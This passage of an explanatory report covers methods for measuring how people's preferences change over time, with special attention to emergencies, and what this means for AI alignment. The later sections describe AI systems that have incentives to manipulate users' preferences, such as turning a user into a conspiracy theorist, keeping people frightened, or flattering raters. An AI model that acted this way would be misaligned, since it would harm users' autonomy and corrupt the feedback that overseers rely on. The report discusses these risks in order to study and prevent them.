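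These figures show how much people's answers vary over about eight days. We can't infer from them how a war or a pandemic would change those answers. The participants were also members of the public judging invented patients. The published stability figures combine repeats within a session with repeats across sessions, but every repeated scenario appeared twice in each session, so the same data could be used to calculate the within-session rate that the noise correction needs.

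### Answers without a preference behind them

Some noise comes from people who have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* cites a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were only weakly related. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Asking more often will not uncover a preference in these cases, and the paper recommends excluding the answers or giving them less weight.

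Other people form a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. The paper treats these answers as a weak signal. They are especially difficult to deal with after a war or an epidemic, because such events bring different considerations to mind. A person asked about location data during an outbreak may think first of infection, and a month later of stalkers. Her answers would change while her values and beliefs stayed the same. Asking her again a few weeks later would help detect this, but asking her twice in one session would not, since the same news is on her mind both times.

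In the paper's tests on two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. A filter that counted differences between a person's answers before and after an event as inconsistency would remove the people whom the event had changed. It should use only questions repeated within a session or between waves with no major event between them.

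### Latent change models

The noise correction gives one figure for a whole group. Latent change models also estimate how much real change differs between people. They treat a person's answers as imperfect signs of a latent level, meaning one that nobody observes directly, and estimate how much that level changes between two waves.

It can do this because it uses several questions about the same thing. Suppose people answer two questions about security before and after an attack. If a person has really come to value security more, both of her ratings should rise. If she misread one question, only that rating should move. The change in each rating is

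change in rating = real change + noise,

and the noise in one question is unrelated to the noise in the other. The covariance of the two changes, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is therefore equal to the variance of the real change. If the changes in each rating have a variance of 1.0 and their covariance is 0.3, about 30 per cent of the variation between people is real and the rest is noise.

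With two waves, the model estimates the average change and how much people vary around it. With more waves, the developer can compare the change across the event with the change in a quiet period. The method also works for choices between two options, if people make several choices that set privacy against public health.

Shared error can still look like real change in a latent change model. Someone in a good mood may give higher ratings to everything, which raises their answers to both security questions together. Subtracting each person's average rating, as researchers often do with Schwartz's values, removes most of this error. The models also need a fairly large sample. With a few hundred people, the estimated variance can be very uncertain, as it was in the Italian pandemic panel.

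### When a question changes its meaning

Neither method works if people understand the question differently after the event. A woman asked how important it is to live in safe surroundings may think of burglary in one year and infection in the next. Her rating could rise because infection worries her more, even though security in general matters to her as much as before. A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way for different groups or at different times.

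A simple equation shows how they test for this:

rating = starting level + weight × value + noise.

A question's weight is how strongly its rating responds to the underlying value. Averages can be compared fairly across waves only if each question keeps the same weight and the same starting level. Suppose three questions about security all have a weight of 0.8, and the value rises by 0.5 points. All three ratings should rise by 0.4. If two do, but the rating for the question about safe surroundings rises by 1.0, the extra 0.6 probably comes from a change in how people read that question. The developer can let that question's starting level differ between waves and estimate the change in the value from the other two.

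This test works only if some questions have kept the same meaning. If the event changes how people read every question in the same way, the ratings will rise together and look like a change in values.

Repeating questions within a session also fails to show whether people have come to interpret them differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives the example of annotators who judge which answer is more helpful. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each may be perfectly consistent. If a disaster moved many annotators from the first meaning to the second, their new answers would be just as consistent as the old ones. The paper suggests interviewing people about how they interpret the criteria. In a panel, a developer could ask a few dozen participants in each wave to explain in their own words what they took the question to mean.

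Describing the options in full is useful when comparing products or policies. "Share your location with health officials for 14 days, after which they delete it" leaves less room for reinterpretation than "contact tracing". If the real policy changes, the developer should keep the old question and add a separate one about the new policy.

### People who drop out

Every panel in this section lost many of its members. Keswani and colleagues could use data from 29 per cent of the people they recruited, although the study lasted only about a week. Welzel and colleagues kept 64 per cent of their German participants and 57 per cent of their British ones for the second wave, about ten months after the first. Kirk and colleagues brought back 35 per cent of the original participants after almost two years.

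In the kidney study, the people who kept returning and passed the attention checks were probably more careful than average, so the noise rate among all recruits may be higher than the measured rate. In the British panel, the share of men rose from 48 per cent in the first wave to 56 per cent among those who answered all three. Weighting can correct that imbalance, but not imbalances that weren't measured, such as those caused by people dropping out because they were ill.

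A developer can at least calculate how much dropout could affect the result. Suppose 40 per cent of the panel leaves and 10 per cent of those who stay have changed their preference. If none of the leavers changed, 6 per cent of the whole panel did. If all the leavers changed, the figure is 46 per cent. A more plausible guess is that leavers changed twice as often as stayers, which gives 14 per cent.

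Two simple measures would narrow this range. The developer could offer people who refuse the full questionnaire a version with only the three or four most important comparisons. The developer could also check whether the people who left had answered differently in earlier waves from those who stayed. If they had, their later answers probably would have differed too.

### Why broad principles look steadier than single choices

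In 2023 the original PRISM study asked people to write down the principles that a language model should follow in every task. About 22 months later, Kirk and colleagues showed 530 of them their old text, and 488 (92 per cent) agreed that it still represented their preferences. In the meantime, the share who used language models daily had risen from 5 to 32 per cent. The researchers also sorted the wishes in the old and new texts by topic. Only the wish for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42 to 50 per cent of participants.

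Single choices can be much less stable, even over a few days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to their own past questions. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. The figure was 74 per cent when they had originally found one answer much better and 59 per cent when they had found it only slightly better.

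These percentages are rough because they come from only ten people. Even if we treat the 75 judgements as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for overall agreement runs from about 57 to 79 per cent, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The researchers also chose pairs whose answers differed substantially, so agreement on more typical pairs may be lower.

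The results from PRISM-X and the three-day retest may be compatible. Suppose a man prefers honest answers to flattering ones and picks the honest answer 80 per cent of the time. If we ask him one question on two occasions, his answers will match 68 per cent of the time. If we ask him nine such questions on each occasion and record which kind of answer he picked more often, the two results will match 96 per cent of the time. His preference is the same throughout, but the second measure is steadier because the errors in nine answers largely cancel out. Stating a general principle probably has a similar effect, since a principle sums up many particular judgements.

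Principles are also vague enough that people can still agree with them after their preferences change. Someone who wrote in 2023 that a model should be honest and polite would probably still agree in 2025, even if she now wanted it to be much blunter about her mistakes. A developer who relied on the 92 per cent could therefore miss a shift in the choices that the reward model has to predict.

The way Kirk and colleagues asked the question may have raised the figure further. People who see their old answer tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring, and agreeing takes less effort than writing a new text. After participants had said whether the old text still represented them, the researchers invited them to edit it to reflect their current preferences, and 248 did. Only 42 had not agreed that it still represented them, so at least 206 people agreed with their old text and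 then changed it.

Most edits were small. People who made any edits added, removed or replaced 121 characters on average, and some only corrected their spelling. But an edit's length is a poor guide to its importance, because deleting the word "never" can reverse a rule.

A developer could measure the effect of anchoring by splitting the panel at random. One half would see their old principles and say whether they still agree. The other half would write new principles before judging the old ones. If agreement were 92 per cent in the first half and 80 per cent in the second, anchoring would account for about 12 percentage points. For repeated comparisons, the simplest way to avoid anchoring is to hide the earlier choice until people have answered again. The developer can then show them both answers and ask whether they changed their minds or made a mistake.

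## Asking about a stated context or after the consequences are known

Repeated questions show whose preferences changed, but a developer also needs to know which circumstances go with which preference so that the model can account for another epidemic or attack. Context-conditioned elicitation means asking for a preference under a stated or observed circumstance and recording that circumstance with the answer. Researchers can describe the circumstance in the question, ask people who are living through it, or ask again once people know how things turned out. Describing it is easiest, but answers about imagined situations and products have poorly predicted how many people actually do something.

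### A score for each option in each context

A static model gives each option one score, r(option), while a context-conditioned model gives it a score for each context, r(option, context). The table uses the scores from the first section's example of the two phone systems.

| | Quiet year | Epidemic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the private system | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Score of contact tracing | 1 | 3 | +2 |
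| Private system minus tracing | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Share choosing the private system | 73% | 27% | −46 points |

The −2 in the third row is the interaction, the amount by which the epidemic changes the gap between the two options. If E is 1 in an epidemic and 0 otherwise, the model is

r(private, E) − r(tracing, E) = 1 − 2E.

The model must let the epidemic's effect differ between the options. A term that lowered every score equally would cancel out when the options are compared, so no amount of data would let the model learn the reversal.

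With 100 answers in each period, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the interaction would run from about −2.6 to −1.4, so that many answers would be enough to establish a reversal this large. But at that rate, 50 pairs of options in four contexts would take 20,000 answers, so a developer has to choose the contexts carefully.

### Describing the circumstance

A vignette is a short description of a situation, and researchers vary some of its details between respondents. Half the respondents might read about a quiet year and the other half about an epidemic. If the versions are assigned at random, any difference between the two groups' answers beyond chance comes from the description.

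*Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit* (Gerdon, 2024) presented people in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom with vignettes that varied the type of data, its recipient and the conditions of its use, in December 2022 and May 2023. The type of data made a particularly large difference, with health data the most acceptable, and preferred recipients differed between countries. If a developer asks only whether people want to share "their data", respondents have to assume these details, and an epidemic may change their assumptions.

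A conjoint experiment varies several features of a product or policy at once and estimates how much each adds to its score. Jonker, de Bekker-Grob and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps*, asked 900 Dutch people in April 2020 to choose 14 times between two invented apps and no app. On average, letting app users attend activities of up to 10 people rather than 3 added 0.56 to an app's score, and telling them exactly when they had been near an infected person added 0.23. Researchers could measure the effect of context by also varying the stated circumstances, such as the number of infections.

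Jonker and colleagues instead kept privacy and security constant by describing the app as meeting European rules. Half the respondents still said they worried about its security. People may not believe the context they are given, so it is worth asking them afterwards whether they did.

### Choosing who gets a hospital bed

Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, asked people to imagine working in a hospital in May 2020, with more COVID-19 patients than critical care beds. They recruited 250 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 193.

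Participants compared rules for allocating beds. The researchers had randomly generated 25 rules that ranked patients by age and days spent waiting, and simulated each one on British data from April to July 2020. Participants saw how many years of life each rule would save, what share of patients would survive, and the chances of surviving and of getting a bed for each of six age groups.

The study tested a method of choosing the most useful questions. It assumes that a person's score for a rule is a weighted sum of the rule's outcomes, with unknown weights. Each answer excludes the weights that contradict it by more than a set margin of error. The method then searches for the question that leads to the best recommendation under the least favourable answer and the least favourable weights still possible.

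Each participant answered ten questions selected this way and ten selected at random, then chose between the two resulting rules. Of the 155 who had a preference, 94 picked the rule based on the method's questions and 61 picked the one based on the random questions. The method therefore led to rules that more people preferred, from the same number of answers, which would help in an emergency, when people have little time.

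The study is weaker evidence of how much people disagreed. Johnston and colleagues point out that 128 of the 193 participants gave a sequence of answers to the method's questions that nobody else gave. But each question allowed three answers, including no preference, so there were 59,049 possible sequences. If all 193 people had clicked at random, nearly all of them would have produced a unique sequence. Noise may therefore explain much of the variety. The sample was also young for a question about age, with 78 per cent under 40 and only 6 per cent aged 50 or over.

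Everyone read about the same emergency, so we cannot tell how it affected their answers. A second group imagining an ordinary winter would have filled the other column of the two-by-two table. The final choice was also between rules for an imaginary hospital, so it tested the questions but not whether people would stand by their choices on a real ward.

### Asking people in the circumstance

Experience sampling sends people short questions during their daily lives and records their circumstances. A developer could ask panel members about the phone systems at random times in a quiet month, then again on the day health officials report an outbreak nearby. Each person's answers would fill both columns of the table, and nobody would have to imagine either situation.

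However, people are not exposed to outbreaks at random. If an outbreak happens just as the government launches an advertising campaign for tracing, the answers will reflect both. The people worst affected may also be too ill or too busy to reply. Frequent questions also burden respondents. Three one-minute prompts a day for two weeks take 42 minutes, while Johnston and colleagues' questionnaire took an average of 6.5 minutes. Asking only after relevant events reduces this burden.

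### BITE: asking again after a related event

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE that does this for conversations with chatbots. It works in five steps:

1. A participant talks to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, perhaps about where to go on holiday. A language model checks whether the conversation belongs to one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework.
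2. If it does, a pop-up asks the participant to rate the conversation on five-point scales for qualities such as accuracy, relevance and trustworthiness.
3. When the participant later opens an email in Gmail, such as a hotel booking, BITE checks whether it has the same topic and similar words.
4. If it does, BITE shows the participant the earlier conversation and asks whether it influenced their decision and whether they would now rate it differently.
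5. BITE asks for permission to share the relevant browsing history from the time between the conversation and the email. Until the participant agrees, this history stays on their computer.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, 71 of which received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. More than two-thirds of the conversations were about homework.

| Rating | Went up | Went down | Average change | p-value |
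|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

Participants mostly lowered their trust, and this was the only statistically significant change. If nothing had really changed, five independent tests would still have a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

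The evidence also seems to come from very few people. All 29 changes in clarity were downwards, so if they were independent, the p-value would be far below one in a million. The reported value is 0.068, which is what the test gives when four people's average ratings fall and nobody else's change. The test probably compared averages for each participant, which is the right approach, but it makes the sample eight people rather than 71 conversations.

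The later event may not have caused a revision, and the researchers treat the email only as a sign that something relevant may have happened. One participant said the repeated surveys made her notice more how readily the chatbot agreed with her, so the study itself may have lowered some ratings. BITE needs a comparison group that rates conversations again after the same delay but without a related email. If trust fell by 0.3 points in that group and by 0.4 points after an email, the event would account for only 0.1 points of the drop.

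BITE also misses many events. It divides the number of different words that the email and the conversation share by the number that appear in either, and prompts for a new rating only if the result exceeds 0.5. If a conversation contains 300 different words and a booking confirmation contains 100, the result cannot exceed one third, even if every word in the email also appears in the conversation. The topic classifier was right 77 per cent of the time in a test on 200 conversations. BITE cannot record conversations on a phone or decisions that leave no trace in Gmail.

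Delayed ratings are most useful when an answer looks right at first and turns out to be wrong. One participant told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described to her, and one of them replied that it had been repealed. She had wanted accurate information all along, but her belief about the answer changed. A reward model trained only on her first rating would have learned to favour the mistake. But this was a small pilot about everyday tasks, and it does not show how ratings would change in a war or a pandemic.

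### Do imagined emergencies predict real choices?

People tend to expect their future preferences to be too similar to their present ones, an error that economists call projection bias. *Assessing Projection Bias in Consumers' Food Preferences* gives the example of hungry shoppers who buy too much because they expect to stay hungry. A simple model is

predicted score = (1 − α) × future score + α × current score,

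where α is the strength of the bias. Contact tracing scores 1 in the quiet year and will score 3 in the epidemic. If α is 0.5, the woman predicts a score of 2, the same as for the private system. A vignette would then suggest that she is indifferent, although in a real epidemic she would choose tracing 73 per cent of the time.

The hot-cold empathy gap is a related error in which calm people misjudge what they will want when they are frightened, hungry or in pain, and people in those states misjudge what they will want when calm. People make the same mistake about what others want. *The economics of decision-making in dementia care and related life-limiting illness* reports that people who make decisions for patients tend to rate the patients' quality of life lower than the patients do. It also cites a study in which people with dementia and their carers agreed more about present health than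 about imagined future health. These findings are a reason to be cautious about asking people far from a disaster what those living through it want.

People can also err in the opposite direction, because they tend to overestimate how strongly they will feel after good and bad events, which *Be optimistic or be cautious?* calls impact bias. Someone who expects to be terrified in an epidemic may overstate how much her preferences will change. We therefore cannot tell from theory alone whether a vignette will predict too small or too large a shift.

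The German survey on health data provides a rare direct test, because respondents in July 2019 had to imagine an outbreak, while those in April 2020 were living through one. Gerdon and colleagues found higher acceptance in the later survey, as projection bias predicts. But different people answered each time, and the second group also knew more about what an epidemic involves.

Preferences also changed during the pandemic. *Psychological factors shaping public responses to COVID-19 digital contact tracing technologies* (Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys of four German samples between March and November 2020. The share who thought it acceptable for the government to access medical records fell from 68 to 35 per cent, even though infections were rising again in November. Acceptance of collecting data on people's contacts fell from 49 per cent in March over the next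 two surveys, then rose to 45 per cent in November. A model with infections as its only context could describe the views on contact data, but it would wrongly predict a recovery in support for access to medical records. To predict that support, the model also needs the length of the emergency as an input.

Even during an emergency, people may not do what they say. In the spring of 2020, between 55 and 64 per cent of Kozyreva and colleagues' respondents found one of three imagined tracking apps acceptable. After Germany launched a real app, 36 to 41 per cent of later respondents said they had downloaded it. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because people can accept an app without wanting it themselves, and the real app differed from some of the imagined ones.

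The Dutch experiment tried to predict use directly, and its error was larger. Jonker and colleagues predicted that 64 per cent of people would adopt the most realistic app. *The Adoption of a COVID-19 Contact-Tracing App* (Hengst, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 28 per cent of the population downloaded the real one. A simple question in Jonker and colleagues' survey came closer, with 43 per cent agreeing that they would use an app if it became available. Projection bias is an unlikely explanation for the gap, because people answered when the epidemic was already under way. But they had to imagine the app, and choosing it in a survey took no effort and carried no risk.

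People who download an app may not use it. *Factors Associated With Using the COVID-19 Mobile Contact-Tracing App* found that 16 per cent of 29,766 people diagnosed with COVID-19 in the Amsterdam region reported using the Dutch app, at a time when about 26 per cent of the population had downloaded it. *The Dutch COVID-19 Notification App* reports that only 45 per cent of users stayed at home after a warning. A developer has to decide whether the model should predict downloading the app, using it or staying at home after a warning.

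Stated intentions predict who will act better than they predict how many people will. Hengst and colleagues surveyed the same Dutch people in autumn 2020 and again that December. Those who reported a stronger intention to use the app in the first survey were more likely to be using it in December, even after the researchers controlled for earlier use.

A developer who knows the real share for one option can use it to correct the others. The predicted share of 64 per cent corresponds to a score 0.58 above that of having no app, while the actual share of 28 per cent corresponds to a score 0.94 below it. The experiment therefore overestimated the app's score by about 1.5 points. Subtracting this from the scores of the worst and best apps in the experiment lowers their predicted shares from 59 to about 24 per cent and from 66 to about 29 per cent. The correction assumes that people exaggerated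 their interest in every app equally, which may not be true for apps with features such as cash rewards.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Cost and burden | Privacy | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vignettes and conjoint experiments | Johnston and colleagues paid $2.50 for 21 comparisons | Needs little personal information | The effect of a described circumstance, including one that has not happened yet | Differences between imagined and real choices |
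| Experience sampling | Many short interruptions over weeks or months | Records people's circumstances and sometimes their location | How one person's preferences vary with real circumstances | Rare events and people too badly affected to answer |
| Asking again after the outcome | Gebreegziabher and colleagues paid each participant $40 to $100 | BITE reads conversations and emails and may collect browsing history | Judgements that change once people learn how an answer worked out | The cause of the change, unless there is a comparison group |

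The hospital study paid about 12 cents per comparison, while BITE paid between $4.50 and $11 for each pair of ratings, although that payment also covered daily surveys. A developer preparing for many possible emergencies can afford to cover most of them only with vignettes. When one of these emergencies happens, the developer can ask people living through it a few of the same questions and check how wrong the vignette answers were.

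BITE's intrusion on privacy would be hard to justify for most preference models. Three of its eight participants wanted more control over what they shared, such as approving individual web addresses. The emails it reads also include text from people who never agreed to take part. Its topic classifier is a language model with 70 billion parameters, too large for most laptops, so a developer who copied the design might have to send private text to a server. A developer could instead schedule a message asking whether the participant took the trip and how useful the advice was, which would collect much of the same information without reading anyone's email.

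### What a written reason adds

A person's written reason for a choice may show what would reverse it, which the choice alone does not. Suppose one person rejects contact tracing because the police might obtain the data, and another rejects it because her phone is too old to run the app. A law against police access might change only the first person's choice.

Researchers can also use written reasons to infer answers that people do not want to give directly. In *To Use or Not to Use a COVID-19 Contact Tracing App*, a survey in Wales, only 66 per cent of participants answered when asked whether they would use an app, while over 95 per cent answered the other closed questions. Almost all of those who skipped the question still gave reasons for being for, against or unsure. The researchers inferred the missing choices from these reasons and estimated that 55.7 per cent planned to use an app,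 21 per cent were unsure and 23.3 per cent were unwilling.

Such inferences depend on how researchers read the text, and people may invent a reason after they have chosen. A developer should therefore label inferred choices as inferred and treat the reasons as hypotheses. The Welsh survey also asked people what would change their minds. If many people say they would accept tracing once a relative fell ill, the developer can add that circumstance to the next vignette and test whether it changes their choices.

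## Deciding which preferences an AI system should follow

Suppose a city council wants an AI system to advise it on police requests to track everyone's phone without a court order. In a quiet year, 40 per cent of people support such tracking. In the week after a terrorist attack, 70 per cent do. A year later only 30 per cent do, because many who supported it have come to regret doing so. The developer has surveyed the same people each time and corrected for noise, so all three figures are accurate. But they don't show whether the advice should reflect what people wanted before the attack, just after it or a year later.

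The example is invented, but opinion can change this much. In Kozyreva and colleagues' German surveys, acceptance of government access to medical records roughly halved within eight months.

Each answer has some merit. Before the attack, people could think calmly but may have underestimated the danger. Just after it, they understood the danger better but were frightened. A year later, they knew how the police had used the data, but the council had to decide without that knowledge. In the week of the attack, the developer could only guess what people would think later.

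Combining the three figures still requires a choice about how much weight to give each one. A plain average gives 47 per cent, so the council should refuse, but counting the week of the attack twice gives 52.5 per cent, so it should agree. A common remedy for outdated data is to give recent answers more weight, but this favours the frightened answers during the crisis and the regretful ones a year later. The developer could ask people which weights to use, but their answer may also depend on when they are asked.

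### A decision process in which rewards change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, state the problem mathematically. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. At each step the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and a reward function scores the step. The standard model has one fixed reward function. A dynamic reward Markov decision process allows it to change, and has five parts:

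- S, the possible states of the world, such as whether phone tracking is in force
- Θ, the possible reward parameters, where each θ stands for a person's state of mind, such as calm, frightened or regretful
- A, the actions open to the system, such as recommending tracking or doing nothing
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ after action a
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to that step

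The joint transition T is the important addition because it allows θ to change through the system's own actions as well as through events that happen whatever the system does, such as an attack. An adviser that keeps showing people alarming news may keep them frightened, and frightened people may then rate its advice highly.

A state of mind here includes beliefs and emotions as well as values, because the usual methods of learning rewards can't separate them.

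Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of Bob. An AI system can turn him into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. If the system does nothing, Bob keeps his original state of mind or returns to it. He scores the two actions as follows.

| Bob's state of mind | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +10 | −100 |
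| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Bob initially wants the system never to show him conspiracy content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he does become one, he wants the system always to show it to him. No policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best by both the original Bob's scores and those he would give as a conspiracy theorist.

One natural approach is to score each step by what Bob thinks at that step. If the system never shows him the content, the total over H steps is 10H. If it always does, the first step scores −100, because the original Bob judges it, and every later step scores +100. The total is

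−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200.

Over two steps, leaving Bob alone scores 20 and influencing him scores 0. Over three, influencing him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30, and the gap keeps growing with more steps. A system that plans three or more steps ahead does best by turning Bob into someone who likes what it shows him. Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for a simple class of cases in which a person can change only once and can't change back. If the long-run average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause the change.

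The sum assumes that a point from the original Bob is worth as much as a point from Bob the conspiracy theorist. Pairwise comparisons can't establish this, because they reveal only differences between scores. If we add 100 to both of the original Bob's scores, he would make the same choices, but doing nothing now earns 110 a step and conspiracy content earns 0, so influencing him never produces as high a total as leaving him alone. Scores fitted separately to calm and frightened people have the same problem, so an arbitrary choice of zero could create or remove an incentive to frighten people.

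Letting people reject every option would supply a zero point, but an emergency can also change how bad it is to get nothing. Asking people how strongly they feel also gives each version of Bob a reason to exaggerate. The original Bob could claim that he would lose 10,000 points by becoming a conspiracy theorist, and the later Bob could reply with a larger number.

### How following initial preferences can lock them in

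A developer might try to remove the incentive by scoring every step with the preferences Bob had at the start. If he starts out disliking conspiracy content, the system leaves him alone. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer measures his preferences, showing him the content scores +100 at every step and doing nothing scores −100. The highest-scoring policy then keeps him a conspiracy theorist and, if he loses interest by chance, draws him back in even though he no longer wants that.

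The same could happen to a reward model trained on ratings from the week of an attack. If frightened people rate alarming content highly, a system that follows their ratings will keep supplying it after they would otherwise have calmed down. Retraining the reward model every month may not help, because if the content has kept people frightened, they will give the same ratings again.

Following a person's initial preferences can also lead the person to reject them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that follows this preference encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates the life and scores it −10 at every step, but the system keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

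### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer could give the system. The third column of the table applies if Bob starts out disliking conspiracy content.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What happens to Bob | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Influenced if the system plans three or more steps ahead | Rewards making people easier to please |
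| Final reward | The person at the end | Influenced even over one step | Ignores what the person wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Left alone | Locks in early preferences and can make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Left alone | Gives no credit for helping people to change for the better; still pushes Derek into poetry |
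| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Left alone | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Left alone | Can favour clickbait, and prevents useful planning |
| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the developer treats as correct | Depends on which one | Somebody has to choose it, and following it can still push people away from it |
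| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | Left alone | Often allows only doing nothing |

Final reward permits influence the most. One step of conspiracy content turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist who scores that step +100, whereas if the system does nothing for a step, he is unchanged and scores it only +10. Carroll and colleagues compare this to standard RLHF, in which raters judge a response after reading it and may reward it for flattering or misleading them. They compare real-time reward to recommender systems that learn from clicks over long periods, and initial reward to learning a reward model once and then training a system on it. These comparisons are approximate, but they suggest that developers often choose an objective without realising it.

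Limiting a system to planning one step ahead is a poor safeguard. In another example, clickbait pleases a user immediately but makes her trust the recommendations less afterwards. A system that plans only one step ahead shows her the clickbait, while one that plans further can predict the loss of trust. Planning further ahead removes some bad incentives but creates others.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD ("UD" stands for unambiguously desirable), accepts a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. Among the policies that pass, it rules out any for which an alternative would be rated higher in one state of mind and no lower in the others. This allows influence that the person would welcome throughout, such as good teaching. But the original Bob rates doing nothing +10 and conspiracy content −100, so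 any use of the content fails. In the council's case, tracking would fail as long as calm people rated it worse than no tracking. That protects their privacy, but if tracking would have prevented a further attack, doing nothing would let that attack happen.

The natural shifts objective follows preference changes that would have happened without the AI system. This is an advantage after a war or an epidemic, though Bob's case doesn't show it. After an attack, the system would follow people's new wish for security, but not if the system had produced that wish. But it is hard to know what people would have wanted without the system, and the objective also follows every change the attack causes, including those that come from panic and false rumours.

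### Whether acceptable help is enough

No rule that uses only the scores can solve the problem in general. Carroll and colleagues show this with Diana, who is lying tired on a couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she scores doing nothing +10 and a nudge −100. Once she has energy, she scores them −100 and +100. Bob's scores are the same and his states change in the same way, so any rule that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the other system to influence Bob.

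Carroll and colleagues nevertheless think that AI systems may be able to help people acceptably. People help friends whose wishes change, even if they have no theory of which wishes should count. Societies also make collective decisions, although theorists have proved that no way of combining different people's preferences can meet every reasonable requirement. On this view, a system can avoid clearly bad choices even when no choice is definitively the best.

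This is plausible, but it is only an analogy. A friend who gives bad advice affects a few people and often sees the consequences, while a widely used system can push millions of people the same way. Elections also work partly because voters can reverse the result a few years later. An acceptable adviser to the council would probably need a similar safeguard. It might recommend allowing tracking for 60 days, then deleting the data and asking people again. The council could then act on people's fear while limiting the harm if they came to regret it. The safeguard would fail if the police had already copied the data.

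### Tests for legitimate change

A developer also needs some way of deciding which changes to go along with. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems inevitably shape what people want, so developers should limit how they do it. In their model, a system tries to improve people's wellbeing subject to five constraints. It should not

- set people's immediate wants against their longer-term goals, identities and values
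- lead people to a result that they reject on looking back
- shift preferences too far or too fast
- make people's factual beliefs less accurate
- close off people's options when it is unsure what they want

Unlike Carroll and colleagues, they separate beliefs from preferences. They also separate the system's actions from the way its designers present choices. Based on the constraints, a developer could run several tests on the support for phone tracking.

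The test of information is whether people keep the new preference after learning accurate facts. The developer could tell a random half of respondents how often tracking has helped to prevent attacks. If 70 per cent of the others support tracking but only 50 per cent of the informed half do, 20 percentage points of support depend on what people believe about its benefits. The test also distinguishes Bob from Diana, if the conspiracy content is false and the trainer tells Diana the truth about exercise. The test is harder to apply in a war, when the facts may be secret or disputed. A system can also mislead people by choosing which true statements to show them.

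Reflection can mean asking people again after a few weeks, or after they have heard the best arguments on both sides. A more demanding version uses the preferences people would have if they were fully informed, impartial and calm. Carroll and colleagues point out that nobody can reach that state, so a developer can't collect those preferences. Even a few weeks may be too long to wait if the council has to decide tomorrow.

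Asking people whether they endorse a change in their preferences doesn't distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because both reject the influence beforehand and approve of it afterwards. A test that requires approval beforehand would block both changes, and one that requires it only afterwards would allow both. Asking is more useful when people can foresee the change. In a quiet year, the developer could ask, "If you came to support phone tracking after an attack, would you want the council to act on that?" If someone says no, that is a reason to discount her later support, though she may have misjudged how an attack would feel.

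The absence of manipulation is the hardest test to turn into a measurement. Kanwal and Tran's nearest equivalent compares people's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, such as no system or a human tutor. They add up the gaps over time and require the total to stay below a limit B:

gap in week 1 + gap in week 2 + … + gap in week T ≤ B.

If, for ten weeks, users of the system rate tracking 0.3 points higher than they otherwise would, the weekly gaps add up to 3 points. A 3-point gap lasting one week gives the same total, so Kanwal and Tran limit the gap at any one time as well as the total. They call this second limit a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits only the size of the gap, not how quickly it opens.

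This constraint measures how much a system changes people, not how. It could therefore rule out honest teaching but allow a lie that shifts preferences only slightly. The formula compares expected preferences, so it can also miss influence that pushes different users in opposite directions.

The most serious objection to Kanwal and Tran's approach is that, in their constraint on looking back, they judge the result by the preferences a person has at the end, which the system may have produced. Bob the conspiracy theorist, for example, would approve of what happened to him. The other constraints might still rule out this outcome, but only if the developer chose a suitable baseline and strict enough limits, and Kanwal and Tran leave these choices open. They acknowledge that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements, and that a baseline of no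 intervention can be wrong when people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

Their approach is most useful for making developers write these decisions down, so that others can dispute them. They also suggest stricter requirements for systems with more influence. On that principle, a tool that people use once to format a document would have to meet few of the requirements, while one that advises a council through a crisis would have to meet most of them.

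### Aligning a system with its role

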